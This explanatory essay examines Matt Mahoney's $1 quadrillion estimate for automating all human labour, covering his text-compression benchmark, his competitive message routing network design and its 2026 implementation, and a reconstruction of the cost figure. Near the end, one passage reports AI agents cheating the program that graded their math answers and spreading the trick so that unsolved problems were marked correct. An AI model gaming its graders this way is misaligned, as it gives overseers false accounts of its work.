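# Matt Mahoney's $1 quadrillion estimate of the cost of artificial general intelligence

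## What did Matt Mahoney claim, and when?

Matt Mahoney is a computer scientist who works on data compression, the storing of files in fewer bits. Mahoney wrote the PAQ series of compression programs and in 2006 created the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a public ranking of programs by how small they can make one gigabyte of text from Wikipedia. Mahoney has also proposed a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which AGI grows out of a worldwide network of computers that run specialist programs and compete for reputation. Mahoney separately estimated that automating all human labour will cost about $1 quadrillion, or a thousand trillion dollars. Mahoney (2025), in *The Future of AI*, dates the design to 2008 and the estimate to 2013.

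Mahoney's estimate covers more than a single machine about as capable as one person, which is what many people mean by AGI. In April 2008, Mahoney told an AGI mailing list that the goal was to do the work people now do for pay, not to duplicate a human brain. Doing all of that work takes far more than one mind. Mahoney later gave the list the $1 quadrillion figure with a reminder that it covered several billion human-level intelligences, which works out to a few hundred thousand dollars each.

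World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so $1 quadrillion is a little over eight years of output. In 2013, when output was below $80 trillion, it was about thirteen years. No company or government could pay that much alone, but under the 2008 design a very large number of people would own the network and share its cost.

### The compression work

Mahoney began working on neural-network compression in 1998 and in 2000 wrote what Mahoney calls the first neural-network text compressor fast enough for practical use. The open-source PAQ series started the same year and drew wider interest in 2004, when it won the Calgary challenge, a contest to shrink a small standard collection of files.

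Until about 2003, the strongest text compressors used a method called prediction by partial match. These programs find the longest earlier passage that matches the most recent text and predict the next character from what followed it. PAQ instead predicts one bit at a time. Many small models each make a prediction from a different context, such as the last few letters or the current word, and a simple neural network learns how much weight to give each model.

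Compression depends on prediction because a compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) starts from a result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that the best code for a string s with probability P(s) is log2(1/P(s)) bits long. A program that gave the next letter a probability of 1/2 can record it in one bit, but if it gave the letter a probability of 1/1,024, it needs ten bits. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of each symbol in turn gives P(s) for a whole text.

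A standard technique called arithmetic coding then turns those probabilities into a file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it at each symbol, keeping a slice proportional to the probability the program gave the symbol that actually came. At the end it writes the shortest binary fraction inside the remaining slice, whose length is within one bit of the optimum. The decompressor runs the same predictor, arrives at the same slices and recovers the symbols. Coding is therefore a solved problem, and how well a program compresses depends on how well it predicts.

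The benchmark also counts the size of the decompressor. Without that rule, a programmer could put a copy of the text in the decompressor and "compress" the file to nothing.

The Hutter Prize developed alongside the benchmark. Jim Bowery had suggested Wikipedia as the test text for a proposed contest, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter funded the prize. Bowery's announcement set the initial fund at 50,000 euros. A program that beat the previous record by 3%, for example, would earn 3% of the fund, or 1,500 euros at the start. The minimum improvement needed to win was 1%.

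### Why Mahoney treats prediction as intelligence

Mahoney first proposed in 1999 that a machine needs only text prediction to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The 2006 rationale gives the argument. Suppose the judge and the person have the same sense of how likely any string of words is, so that they would answer any question alike and each would notice an answer the other would not give. Suppose also that the machine can compute this probability, P(s), for every string s. Given a question q, it can then calculate the probability of any answer a as P(qa)/P(q), the probability of the question and answer together divided by that of the question alone. If the machine picks its answers from that distribution, they follow the same pattern as the person's, and the judge cannot tell the two apart.

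Mahoney argues that the test is easier for the machine because real people do not share one model of language. A judge who expects people to differ will attribute the machine's oddities to ordinary variation. The machine also benefits when a judge fails to notice an unlikely answer.

Mahoney distinguishes modelling language from coding it to answer the objection that people are good at language but bad at compressing files. People readily tell that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod", and this modelling is the hard part. But they cannot attach the exact, repeatable probabilities to sentences that coding requires, because neurons are noisy and a person's expectations shift with learning and forgetting. A computer repeats its calculation exactly, so coding adds little to the difficulty of modelling for a machine.

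Mahoney also relies on a theorem that Hutter proved in 2000. If an agent seeks reward in an unknown environment that a computer could simulate, its best policy is to assume that the environment is run by the shortest program consistent with everything it has observed so far. Finding that program means compressing the observations as much as possible. No algorithm can do this in general, so the theorem gives no method for reaching the ideal it describes. It does explain why Mahoney regards compression as more than a convenient proxy.

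The benchmark's target is human performance. Shannon had people guess a text one character at a time and concluded in 1950 that written English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney simulated the guessing game with known models and settled on about 1 bit, plus roughly a quarter of a bit for capitals and punctuation. By November 2023 the leading program had compressed the gigabyte to about 107 million bytes, or 0.86 bits per character. It used a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots.

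The score of 0.86 appears to beat the human figure, but the two are only loosely comparable. The Wikipedia file is full of formatting tags that compress easily, and when Mahoney launched the benchmark nobody had measured how well people predict its text. The score is also an average over every character, so a program can improve it considerably by predicting spelling and markup while still failing on the rare sentence that takes real thought. A good average therefore doesn't show that a machine gets P(s) right for all strings, which the Turing-test argument requires.

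Text prediction also covers only part of the work that the $1 quadrillion is meant to buy. The 2006 argument is about systems that read and write, and leaves out vision and robotics. Mahoney held that a machine can learn through language anything a verbal test can check, just as a blind person can say what colour the sky is after being told. This does not extend to abilities such as swimming or recognising a face, and many jobs depend on abilities of that kind. Mahoney later acknowledged the gap on the mailing list, naming vision, music and robotics as requirements for AGI that a text benchmark does not measure.

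The rationale anticipates Mahoney's later cost estimate. In his view, a program that could predict the benchmark text as well as a person would solve the problem of how to build a language model, but collecting the knowledge that an AI needs for a particular job "is a different problem". Mahoney also estimates how much one person knows. Someone who reads, writes, talks or listens for several hours a day processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime, which compresses to 10^9 bits at 1 bit per character. The psychologist Tom Landauer had reached the same number for human long-term memory in 1986, based on rates of learning and forgetting.

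### From the 2008 design to the 2025 essay

Mahoney was already discussing AGI in terms of cost in April 2008, writing to the mailing list that it had to be cheaper than human labour, which Mahoney put at $10,000 a year worldwide. AGI was at least 10 to 15 years off if Mahoney's guess about the computing required was right and computing costs kept halving every year and a half to two years. If there turned out to be no shortcut to simulating the brain, it was 30 years off, or about 2038.

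That September another member of the list, Steve Richfield, suggested spending a billion dollars or so on many different approaches to see which would yield easy gains, and doubted that success would take a trillion. Mahoney answered that researchers had made the easy gains by the early 1960s, and that companies such as Google and Microsoft had the motive and billions of dollars but still had not succeeded. Mahoney clearly thought Richfield's figures were too low, but he did not give his own in that reply.

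The design dates from the same year. It drew on Mahoney's 1998 master's thesis, which used computer simulations to test an index spread over many machines. By July 2011 Mahoney was promoting it on another mailing list as a public pool of messages that a network would pass to whichever people or programs could use them. Mahoney expected writing the software that lets the computers communicate to be a small job, comparable to creating the first versions of HTTP and HTML, the Web's basic standards, which Mahoney said took one person six weeks. Filling the network would be the equivalent of building the Web itself, with "enormous costs of providing the human knowledge" and the computing to go with it. Mahoney was therefore already treating human knowledge as a main expense in 2011, as in the later estimate, but gave no dollar figure.

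During the same period, Alexander Kruel interviewed Mahoney about AI and its risks. Kruel, who posted on the blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, sent researchers a standard list of questions between 2011 and 2013. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, lists Mahoney's interview among those that Kruel published elsewhere and did not repost on LessWrong. Kruel asked by what year the interviewee saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he interviewed 37 experts, and the median answers among those who gave full numbers were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

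Those medians are of little use for judging Mahoney's own target, because Kruel asked about four kinds of skilled mental work. The $1 quadrillion is the price of automating every job, including cleaning and nursing, in enough quantity to replace the whole workforce. Someone could consistently expect AI to match human scientists by 2035 but the full automation of labour to take much longer.

Mahoney dates the estimate to 2013. It next appears in a message to the AGI list, whose archived copy is undated. The message was probably written around 2018, because in it Mahoney summarizes the previous 20 years of research, and the neural compression work began in 1998. Mahoney reduces that research to three hypotheses: that the best language models are neural networks, that intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing time and memory, and that automating all human labour with AGI will "probably"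 cost $1 quadrillion. Mahoney claims to have evidence for each hypothesis, but not proof.

Mahoney's third hypothesis, the price, has little support compared with the others. For the first two, Mahoney could point to tests of thousands of versions of some 200 compression programs. For the price, Mahoney cited the 1998 thesis, as evidence that a distributed index can grow very large and survive failures, and an argument that an AI sealed off from the world cannot improve itself without limit. The thesis bears on whether the network could work, and the argument, if it holds, rules out one cheaper route to AGI, but neither provides a dollar figure. Mahoney conceded in the same message that cheaper routes might exist.

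The latest version is in the essay of 25 December 2025, a gloomy piece about people living alone among machines that grant their every wish. Mahoney is more specific there about where the money goes, attributing most of the cost to collecting 1 Gb of knowledge from each person "as fast as we can speak or type". If Gb means gigabit, this is the same 10^9 bits as in the 2006 rationale. Mahoney adds that the point may be obvious now, since three years of AI had made no dent in the job market.

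In the essay, Mahoney dates the design to 2008 and the cost estimate to 2013 from memory, seventeen and twelve years later. Mahoney is not careful about the order of events elsewhere in the essay, and describes taking up the compression work "instead of" building the first piece of the network, although PAQ began in 2000 and the benchmark in 2006, before the design existed. However, the older messages do fit the two dates. In July 2011 Mahoney was already referring readers to a written version of the design and calling the costs enormous, but gave no figure. By about 2018 Mahoney was giving the figure as a hypothesis that Mahoney thought probable. A 2013 date for the estimate is consistent with both, and it makes the $1 quadrillion a later addition to the 2008 proposal.

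## How was the network meant to work, and was anything like it built?

Mahoney named the network's protocol competitive message routing (CMR). Each computer is a peer that can send, receive, store and forward messages. Peers pass each message to the peers that seem most relevant, and those that do this well earn a better reputation. To a user, the network would look like an email program without a "to" box, because users don't address their messages to anyone.

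Mahoney wanted to start with an application called Mailpool, which would guess what a user cares about by matching keywords in the user's earlier posts. In July 2011 he suggested it to Pitt (2011) and other developers of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, who were discussing how to spread their program over many machines. Mahoney proposed running many copies of OpenCog, each specializing in one field. A copy would answer questions in its field, forward related ones to other experts and ignore everything else, so that a single computer could handle the load. Ben Goertzel, the project's leader, wrote in the same discussion that the project had no money or volunteers for a distributed rewrite. He wanted to get OpenCog's algorithms working together on single machines first.

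Mahoney still told the group that making the peers intelligent would be much harder than the protocol. In his written proposal he mentioned a cost estimate without giving the figure, so some estimate existed by 2011, two years before the date he now gives for the $1 quadrillion estimate.

### How a message travels

In the protocol's example, Alice posts "What is the largest planet?" and the question reaches Bob. Bob passes it to Charlie with a note that Alice asked it a minute ago. Charlie has kept a message from last year in which Dave said that Jupiter is the largest planet, and sends this message to both Alice and Bob. Alice does not need to know that Charlie or Dave exists, and Bob can now answer the next person who asks.

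An implementation from 2026, in the programming language Rust, shows what Bob's computer does with the question. In *cmr_core/protocol.rs*, a message consists of a signature, the text and a list of the addresses it has passed through, with the time at which each one sent it. In *cmr_core/router.rs*, a peer takes each message through these steps:

1. It checks the list of addresses and times. It rejects the message if a time is in the future or out of order, or if its own address is already on the list, because then the message has gone round in a circle.
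2. It checks that the sender has not been sending too much and has a good enough reputation.
3. It verifies any signature with a secret key that it shares with the sender.
4. It discards the message if it already has a copy.
5. It rejects executable files, and text with so little internal structure that it is probably junk.
6. It compares the message with the ones it has stored and picks out the closest matches.
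7. It stores the message and forwards it.

When a new message matches stored ones, the peer forwards the new message to the addresses listed on each match and sends the matches to the addresses listed on the new message. Alice's question therefore goes towards people who have handled messages about planets, and old messages about planets go back to Alice.

### Measuring relevance by compression

To find matches, a peer needs a number for how closely two messages are related. CMR gets it from a compression program, since a compressor saves space by predicting text and a related message helps it to predict. The compression distance between messages X and Y is

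D(X,Y) = C(XY) − C(X) + C(YX) − C(Y)

where C(X) is the compressed size of X, and XY is X followed by Y. The first difference, C(XY) − C(X), is the extra space that Y needs once the compressor has seen X. The second is the extra space that X needs once the compressor has seen Y.

Suppose X compresses to 40 bytes and Y to 50. If they are related and compress to 70 bytes together, in either order, the distance is (70 − 40) + (70 − 50) = 50. If they have nothing in common, they compress to 90 bytes together and the distance is (90 − 40) + (90 − 50) = 90. Two identical messages have a distance close to zero.

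Even a simple compressor would detect the words "the largest planet" in both Alice's question and Dave's answer. But if Alice had asked which world in the solar system is the most massive, the two messages would share hardly any wording, and only a compressor that had learned what the words mean could match them. Mahoney recognised this in 2011, when he called working out which messages answer which others "an AI problem" and left the choice of the best method to market competition. The formula therefore specifies what a peer should measure, but the peers' owners would have to supply most of the intelligence.

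The formula also works poorly when the texts differ greatly in length. Suppose an astronomy expert's messages together compress to 1,000 bytes, and adding Alice's 40-byte question brings the total to only 1,010. The expert's messages predict the question very well, yet the distance is (1,010 − 40) + (1,010 − 1,000) = 980. A newcomer with 50 bytes of unrelated messages scores 90 and looks much closer. The Rust program joins everything it has stored from each neighbour and ranks neighbours by this distance, so it would tend to pass over the experts with the longest records. Using only the second difference would rank the expert first, with a score of 10 against the newcomer's 40.

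### Why peers would carry other people's messages

Mahoney expected the network to be hostile, so the design does not rely on goodwill. He assumed that the average message has negative value to its recipient, because reading takes time and most messages interest only a few people. The loss is much greater for people than for machines, since human time is worth far more than storage space.

Anyone who wants an audience needs peers to pass their messages on, and peers have reason to favour senders who have been useful before. A peer with a good reputation can also charge for ranking a message higher, much as a popular website charges for advertising. Mahoney gave this income as the reason to do the dull work of routing. A peer that routes messages for free at first builds a reputation that it can charge for later.

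The network would work even if peers chose recipients at random. If each peer sends two copies of a message, the number of peers receiving it roughly doubles at each step, so reaching n peers takes about log2(n) steps, or 20 for a million peers and 30 for a billion. Mahoney said that a message would eventually reach every peer this way. This slightly overstates its reach, because copies soon start going to peers that already have the message. If each peer forwards it only once, about a fifth never receive it. (The share m that never receives it satisfies m = e^(−2(1−m)), which gives about 0.20.) Further rounds of sending would reach the rest.

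The bigger problem is that every peer would have to handle every message in the world. Mahoney accepted that indiscriminate copying would stop working as the network grew and that peers would then have to specialise. A peer would learn what its neighbours knew by keeping their messages and comparing new ones with them. Peers that chose recipients well would get better treatment for their own messages in return.

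### The 1998 simulations

Specialisation creates a search problem, because no single peer has a full list of which peers specialise in what. Mahoney proposed a distributed index, in which each peer holds part of that list and links to other peers with related parts. He tested such an index in simulation in the master's thesis behind the design (Mahoney 1998).

The index was a network of linked items, arranged in a space so that similar items lay close together. A search moved at each step to the linked item nearest to its target, a method called hill climbing. It could get stuck at an item with no neighbour closer to the target. The index therefore tested each update with random searches and added links that led around dead ends, congestion and broken machines.

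In the simulations, the work needed to answer a query grew a little faster than the logarithm of the number of items. Going from a million items to a trillion would multiply that work by two or three, while checking every item would multiply it by a million. The work needed for an update grew somewhat faster, at a little over the square of the logarithm. Mahoney rated this as comparable to the Domain Name System, which finds the machine behind a web address, and better than the Web search engines of the time.

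These results hold only if the number of dimensions of the space (roughly, the number of independent ways items can differ) is fixed or grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. This condition may be hard to meet when messages can be about anything. The binary logarithm of a trillion is about 40, but current systems that match texts by meaning often describe each text with hundreds or thousands of numbers.

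Network capacity is another constraint. Li, Loo and colleagues, at MIT and Berkeley, estimated what it would take to search the whole Web by keyword over a peer-to-peer network. One method they considered was to send each query to many peers. Another was to have each peer store lists of the pages containing certain words, and to compare the relevant lists for each query. Simple versions of both needed more capacity than the network had, although the researchers proposed improvements. Their study, which did not test Mahoney's index, shows that a search with few steps can still be impractical if each step moves too much data.

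### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, an AI researcher, questioned the design on a mailing list in July 2011. He first asked why peers would not delete all information if, as the design assumed, it had negative value. Mahoney replied that information had negative value only on average, and that some of it was valuable to some people.

Demski next argued that relevance depends on more than similarity. Someone who posts a short essay might like to see a few similar ones, preferably by experts, but not hundreds. What people want to read depends on their goals, which a measure of shared content does not capture. Mahoney called this a good point. He noted that a peer can store hundreds of similar messages in little space, because they compress well together, while a person has to read them at full length. For quality he relied on reputation, with users trusting whoever their trusted contacts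 recommended. That helps users find reliable sources, but a peer can't use it to work out what a user is trying to do. Mahoney conceded that peers would need intelligence to judge relevance and reliability, and again expected the market to select the best ones.

Demski also doubted that the design would weaken large companies, since he expected them to run most of the important routing points. Mahoney answered that messages would travel by many paths, so nobody could block them by controlling a few peers. He said large companies would keep the advantage of a better reputation but lose the advantage of holding a bigger copy of the Web and updating it faster. When Demski asked what would encourage small players, Mahoney said that anyone could join, "just like anyone can start a website or a blog now".

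That comparison supports Demski's view. Anyone could start a website in 2011, but a few companies still controlled most of what people found online. In Mahoney's network, a well-known peer could also charge more for ranking and spend the money on better hardware and software, which would further improve its reputation. Although the design makes it hard to shut out competitors, it does little to stop users from choosing the same few peers.

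### The 2026 implementation

Mahoney never wrote the first peer. In February 2026 a developer who uses the name turtle261 released a version in Rust under an open-source licence. The core library, *cmr-core 0.2.0*, includes a test of whether it conforms to Mahoney's paper. A companion program, *cmr-peer 0.2.0*, turns a computer into a peer that can receive messages over several standard internet protocols. The program runs compression in a separate process and has a web page where the owner can monitor the peer, according to the documentation in *Crate cmr_peer*.

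The developer also corrected what looked like a security mistake in Mahoney's paper. As the developer read it, the paper's design signs a message by putting a secret key in front of it and running both through SHA-256, a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. An attacker who sees the fingerprint could add text to the end of the message and calculate a valid fingerprint for the result without knowing the key. The Rust version prevents this by using HMAC, a standard method that applies the function twice.

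Even with the correction, a signature identifies only the last peer to send a message, because each peer removes the previous signature and signs again with the key it shares with the next peer. Alice can confirm that Charlie sent the message about Jupiter, but she has to trust Charlie's claim that Dave wrote it. In 2011 Mahoney had described the protocol as a secure way to identify a message's author, but this version does not do that.

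The competition for reputation is also mostly missing. The router lowers a sender's score by 4 points for a bad signature and by 0.1 for a duplicate, and raises it by 0.4 for each ordinary message it accepts, whether or not anyone finds it useful. This discourages abuse but does not reward good answers. Other software could adjust the scores, so someone could add the missing part. There is no sign so far of a public network running the program. Two other software packages, probably the project's own peer and client, use the core library.

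### The AI that arrived instead

The AI systems people use today came mainly from a few companies that train very large models. They give users much of what Mahoney wanted. In 2011 he complained that people had to remember which website or program to use for each task, and wrote that they should be able to "just tell the computer what we want". Chatbots allow this without a market of specialists. The company trains one model on text from millions of people and owns the result. Those people don't build up a reputation they can charge for, whereas in Mahoney's network they would have.

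Agent-to-agent protocols, which let AI programs with different owners exchange messages, have more in common with CMR. For example, A2A, which Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent find another agent with the right skill and give it a task, so independent specialists can work together. However, the sender still chooses the recipient, whereas Mahoney wanted the network to choose. These protocols also share the weakness in the Rust version's signatures. Chapman (2026), in a proposal for a more secure protocol, notes that existing ones verify who is calling and protect the connection, but leave no way to prove what the other party said if that party denies it.

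Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and reply to one another, is also a public message pool of sorts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, expects people to come across huge numbers of agents in such places, talking in ways that no human can follow. Clark argues that people will need translation agents to represent them there and will have to work hard to keep those agents loyal. Mahoney's network would depend on a similar go-between, because a peer selects which messages its user sees. But Mahoney specified natural language for the messages so that people could always read them.

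Some groups have tried to spread the training of models over the internet. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Contributors around the world supplied the computing power. They shared the work roughly as Mahoney imagined, but they produced a single model rather than a network of competing ones, and they were only refining a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained.

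The project most similar to Mahoney's network may be Hyperspace's *AGI*, a peer-to-peer project in which AI agents run experiments, share their findings and keep shared leaderboards. According to Starlog, the agents work in five areas, including machine learning and finance, and also train models together without a central coordinator. The leaderboards give agents something to compete for, as reputation would in CMR. But the agents mostly share the results of their own experiments, whereas Mahoney's peers would mostly share what people know. Hyperspace describes the project as at "Day 1".

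Goertzel, who had no resources for a distributed OpenCog in 2011, has since taken up the idea too. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* describes a plan to use one programming language for both an AGI's reasoning and contracts on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. The blockchain was still being rolled out when he wrote.

The most impressive results from large groups of agents have come from single companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that month that about 10,000 of the company's agents found the proof in 88 hours. Dividing a hard problem among many programs is close to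 Mahoney's idea, but OpenAI owned all the agents and paid for all the computing, so it did not need reputations or advertising to make them cooperate.

Common ownership can also help mistakes spread. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a team of Google DeepMind agents that worked on 71 mathematical problems and shared a library of what they had learned. The team had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to cheat the program that graded the answers. The trick spread through the library, and 27 minutes later the team had used it to get the other 34 marked correct. Mahoney's peers would each keep their own store and judge the source of every message, which might have slowed the spread. However, his design relies on competition, and the researchers classed 5% of the agents as having hesitated and then cheated under competitive pressure. Another 24% refused to cheat and took steps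 such as reporting the others. A reputation system could use such reports if peers believed them.

Some people interested in Mahoney's proposal cared mainly about who would own AGI. The P2P Foundation's wiki entry *P2P AGI* mentions the proposal alongside a warning that AGI controlled by one corporation would be dystopian. In the 2025 essay, Mahoney recalls that he was more concerned with performance, reliability, and avoiding a single point of failure. But in 2011 he had already told Demski that a few companies such as Google and Microsoft should not decide which parts of the internet people see. By 2025 he was worried about "a few billionaires controlling everything you see on the internet", but he no longer offered the network as a remedy, writing that "it's too late for that now."

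## How is the figure of $1 quadrillion reached, and do its premises hold?

In the 2025 essay, Mahoney attributes most of the $1 quadrillion to the cost of collecting about one gigabit (10^9 bits) of knowledge from each person at the speed of speech or typing. He gives no arithmetic there, so the calculation below is a reconstruction. It uses ordinary figures and arrives at the same total, but Mahoney may have used other numbers.

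Someone who speaks 150 words a minute, at 6 characters a word including the space, produces 15 characters a second. Mahoney takes a figure of 1 bit per character from Shannon's work, which makes this 15 bits a second. Saying 10^9 bits takes about 18,500 hours, or a little over nine years of full-time work. At $7 an hour, that time costs about $130,000 a person, or about $1 quadrillion for 8 billion people.

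The speaking time is 18,500 hours whether "1 Gb" means a gigabit of knowledge or a gigabyte of text, because a gigabyte of text has 10^9 characters.

Mahoney's own wage figures give a similar total. In April 2008 he put the average wage worldwide at $10,000 a year, growing at 3–4% a year. By 2013 that would be about $12,000, or $6 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. With 7.2 billion people alive in 2013, the total is about $0.8 quadrillion.

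The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the inputs could reasonably be two or three times higher or lower. One of them could change the answer a hundredfold:

| Change to the calculation | Total |
|---|---|
| No change | $1.0 quadrillion |
| People type at 40 words a minute instead of speaking | $3.9 quadrillion |
| English carries 0.6 bits per character, Shannon's low figure | $1.7 quadrillion |
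| English carries 1.3 bits per character, Shannon's high figure | $0.8 quadrillion |
| Only the world's 3.6 billion or so workers take part | $0.5 quadrillion |
| 99% of what each person knows is shared or already written down | $10 trillion |

The last row matters most because people's knowledge overlaps. Two electricians, for example, know the same wiring rules, and a machine has to learn them only once. If just 1% of each person's gigabit is new, collecting it takes 185 hours and costs about $1,300 per person. Nobody has measured the true share, so the estimate depends heavily on a near guess.

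The saving also depends on people leaving out information the machine already has. An electrician who talks about the job for 185 hours will mostly repeat what other electricians have said. To reduce the cost to $10 trillion, the machine would have to ask good questions, which requires a fairly capable AI. Collection should therefore get cheaper as AI improves, but the reconstruction uses the same cost for every bit.

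### The value of labour

The estimate of $1 quadrillion can also be reached by valuing human labour. Workers receive roughly half of world output, or about $60 trillion a year. An asset that pays W dollars a year for ever is worth W/r today, where r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors could get elsewhere. At 6%, $60 trillion a year is worth $1 quadrillion.

This sum is also sensitive to the rate r and to wage growth. A rate of 4% gives $1.5 quadrillion. If wages grow at a rate g, the formula becomes W/(r − g), so 3% growth with the original r doubles the answer to $2 quadrillion.

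The larger problem is that a thing's value limits what buyers would pay for it but does not determine what it costs to make. In 1940 many offices employed people to do arithmetic by hand. At their wages, the arithmetic computers do today would cost more than the whole world earns, yet it costs very little. Similarly, once software can do a job, employers have no reason to pay much more for that job than the software costs to run.

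A defender of the estimate could reply that AGI's value would raise its cost. Companies competing for $1 quadrillion might spend most of that amount, just as prospectors in a gold rush can together spend more than the gold is worth. People might also demand a share of what their knowledge will earn, rather than accept $7 an hour for it. Mahoney's network would have helped them do so, because it let people charge for a good reputation.

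The gold-rush reply may be right about total spending, but that total would be what companies chose to spend, which could be far more than the job required. Holding out for a higher price works only for people whose knowledge nobody else can supply. An accountant has little bargaining power if another accountant has already sold the same knowledge.

Today's wages are also an uncertain guide to what machine labour would be worth. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* starts from a standard formula for output, Y = AL^aK^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and A is the level of technology. Because a is less than 1, each extra worker adds less than the one before. If a is 1/2, to match the half of output that workers receive, and machines double the supply of labour while capital stays the same, output rises by 41%, or about $50 trillion, and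 the hourly wage falls by 29%. That gain is less than the $60 trillion that human workers earned before. If capital also grew, or if there were many more machine workers than human ones, the gain could be far larger than today's wage bill.

### How much knowledge is left to collect?

Language models avoided most of the collection cost by learning from text that people had already written for other reasons. *Sam Altman Wants 7 Trillion* gives 300 billion tokens for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and 13 trillion for GPT-4, but notes that another source put GPT-4 at 6 trillion. A token is a word or piece of a word, about four characters long on average. At 1 bit per character, 13 trillion tokens hold about 5 × 10^13 bits, as much as Mahoney allows for 52,000 people. Trained on that much text, GPT-4 could write usable code, summarize contracts and answer medical questions.

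There is much more text than that, but nowhere near a gigabit per person. *Sam Altman Wants 7 Trillion* expresses doubt that all the world's books, messages and emails, even with images and video added, would reach 100 trillion tokens. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Three hundred trillion tokens is about 1.2 × 10^15 bits, or a gigabit each for 1.2 million people.

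Eight billion gigabits is 8 × 10^18 bits, nearly 7,000 times the public stock. Even if 99% of it is shared, the remaining 8 × 10^16 bits are almost 70 times that stock. The real gap is wider because web pages repeat one another so often. By volume, then, Mahoney is right that most of what people know has never been published.

But machines may not need most of it to do people's jobs. Each new human worker has to be trained separately, whereas a company can train one model and run many copies. The cost of knowledge then depends more on how many different jobs there are than on how many people do them. The US government classifies jobs into about 870 detailed occupations. If an AI company paid 1,000 people in each occupation $50 an hour to dictate a full gigabit each, it would spend about $800 billion, less than a thousandth of Mahoney's figure.

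*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) questions the common assumption that people can clone an AI system as many times as they like. Each running copy needs hardware, which costs money. But this is a computing cost, and the knowledge remains as cheap to copy as before.

The better argument for Mahoney is that people doing the same job know different things. A nurse knows which patient hides pills, and a mechanic knows which valve sticks in cold weather. *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the website of the Hutter Prize, likens the benchmark's gigabyte of Wikipedia to the non-visual knowledge of an average adult. The amounts may be similar, but Wikipedia contains nothing about that patient or that valve. Such local knowledge also goes out of date, so someone would have to keep collecting it.

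Some knowledge is hard to get even from people who are willing to talk. Steve Richfield, who had learned unpublished findings by talking to researchers, told Mahoney in 2008 that laboratory scientists know far more than they write down, because their profession discourages them from publishing anything they can't prove. He gave the example of a researcher who finds that only about one synapse in 200 seems to have any effect but can't document the count. Some skills, such as how hard to press when sanding a door, are difficult to put into words at all, so a calculation based on speaking speed doesn't apply to them.

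On the other hand, an AI agent with access to a company's emails, records and meetings can pick up a good deal of local knowledge while it works, taking little of anyone's time. It can also practise a task and learn from the results, which is how companies now train models to write software. The reconstruction prices every bit as if a person had to stop work and say it aloud, but much of the knowledge will probably cost less to acquire.

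For many jobs, knowledge isn't the main obstacle to automation. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* reviewed the largest occupations in the United States and judged that cashiers and fast-food workers kept their jobs for reasons other than the quality of AI. It also judged that machines were unlikely to replace labourers cheaply in the near future, since the work is physical and the surroundings keep changing. AI has improved a great deal since 2022, but robots still have to be built one at a time. A billion of them at $20,000 each would cost $20 trillion, twice the cost of knowledge in the last row of the table.

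### What companies pay experts

AI companies now pay people for what they know, as Mahoney expected, but they buy it very differently from how the reconstruction assumes. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other specialists to write and grade AI training material, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. Surge AI, a competitor, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024.

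Mercor's payments of $1.5 million a day come to about $550 million a year. At $85 an hour, they bought roughly 17,600 hours of work a day, nearly as much time as one person would need to dictate a gigabit. At that pace, collecting a gigabit from each of 8 billion people would take more than 20 million years.

The companies show no sign of wanting to. They pay about twelve times the $7 in the reconstruction, but to tens of thousands of people instead of billions, and only for the parts of a job that a model still gets wrong. A lawyer might write a hard question and a checklist for marking the answer, which the model then uses to practise many times. This suggests that a small amount of well-chosen knowledge can replace a lot of dictation, at least in professions where experts agree on what a good answer looks like. It is weaker evidence about the nurse's patients, whom no outside expert could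 describe.

### How much computing does prediction need?

Mahoney's other premise is that intelligence, by which he meant the accuracy of text prediction, grows with the logarithm of computing time and memory. Under such a law, steady progress requires exponential growth in computing, because each tenfold increase brings the same improvement. He had observed the trend only up to 32 gigabytes of memory and 10^6 operations per byte of text. He set the human level at 10^13 bits of memory and 10^14 operations per character, assuming that people use a tenth of the brain for language.

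The memory target is only 40 times higher than the 32 gigabytes (about 2.6 × 10^11 bits) in Mahoney's evidence. The target for operations is 100 million times higher than his evidence, and a trend can easily change over such a range.

The benchmark's results give some idea of the trend's shape. The table lists four older programs, then the four current leaders, with figures from the March 2026 update of Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*. Sizes are for the full gigabyte and include the decompressor.

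| Program | Time | Memory | Size (million bytes) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 1.7 minutes | 1.6 MB | 322.6 | 2.58 |
| ppmd | 15 minutes | 256 MB | 184.0 | 1.47 |
| zpaq | 1.9 hours | 14 GB | 142.3 | 1.14 |
| paq8hp12any | 10 hours | 1.9 GB | 132.4 | 1.06 |
| jax-compress | 31 hours | 42 GB | 113.4 | 0.91 |
| fx2-cmix | 76 hours (to decompress) | 8.8 GB | 110.4 | 0.88 |
| cmix v21 | 173 hours | 31 GB | 108.2 | 0.87 |
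| nncp v3.2 | 67 hours | 7.6 GB | 107.3 | 0.86 |

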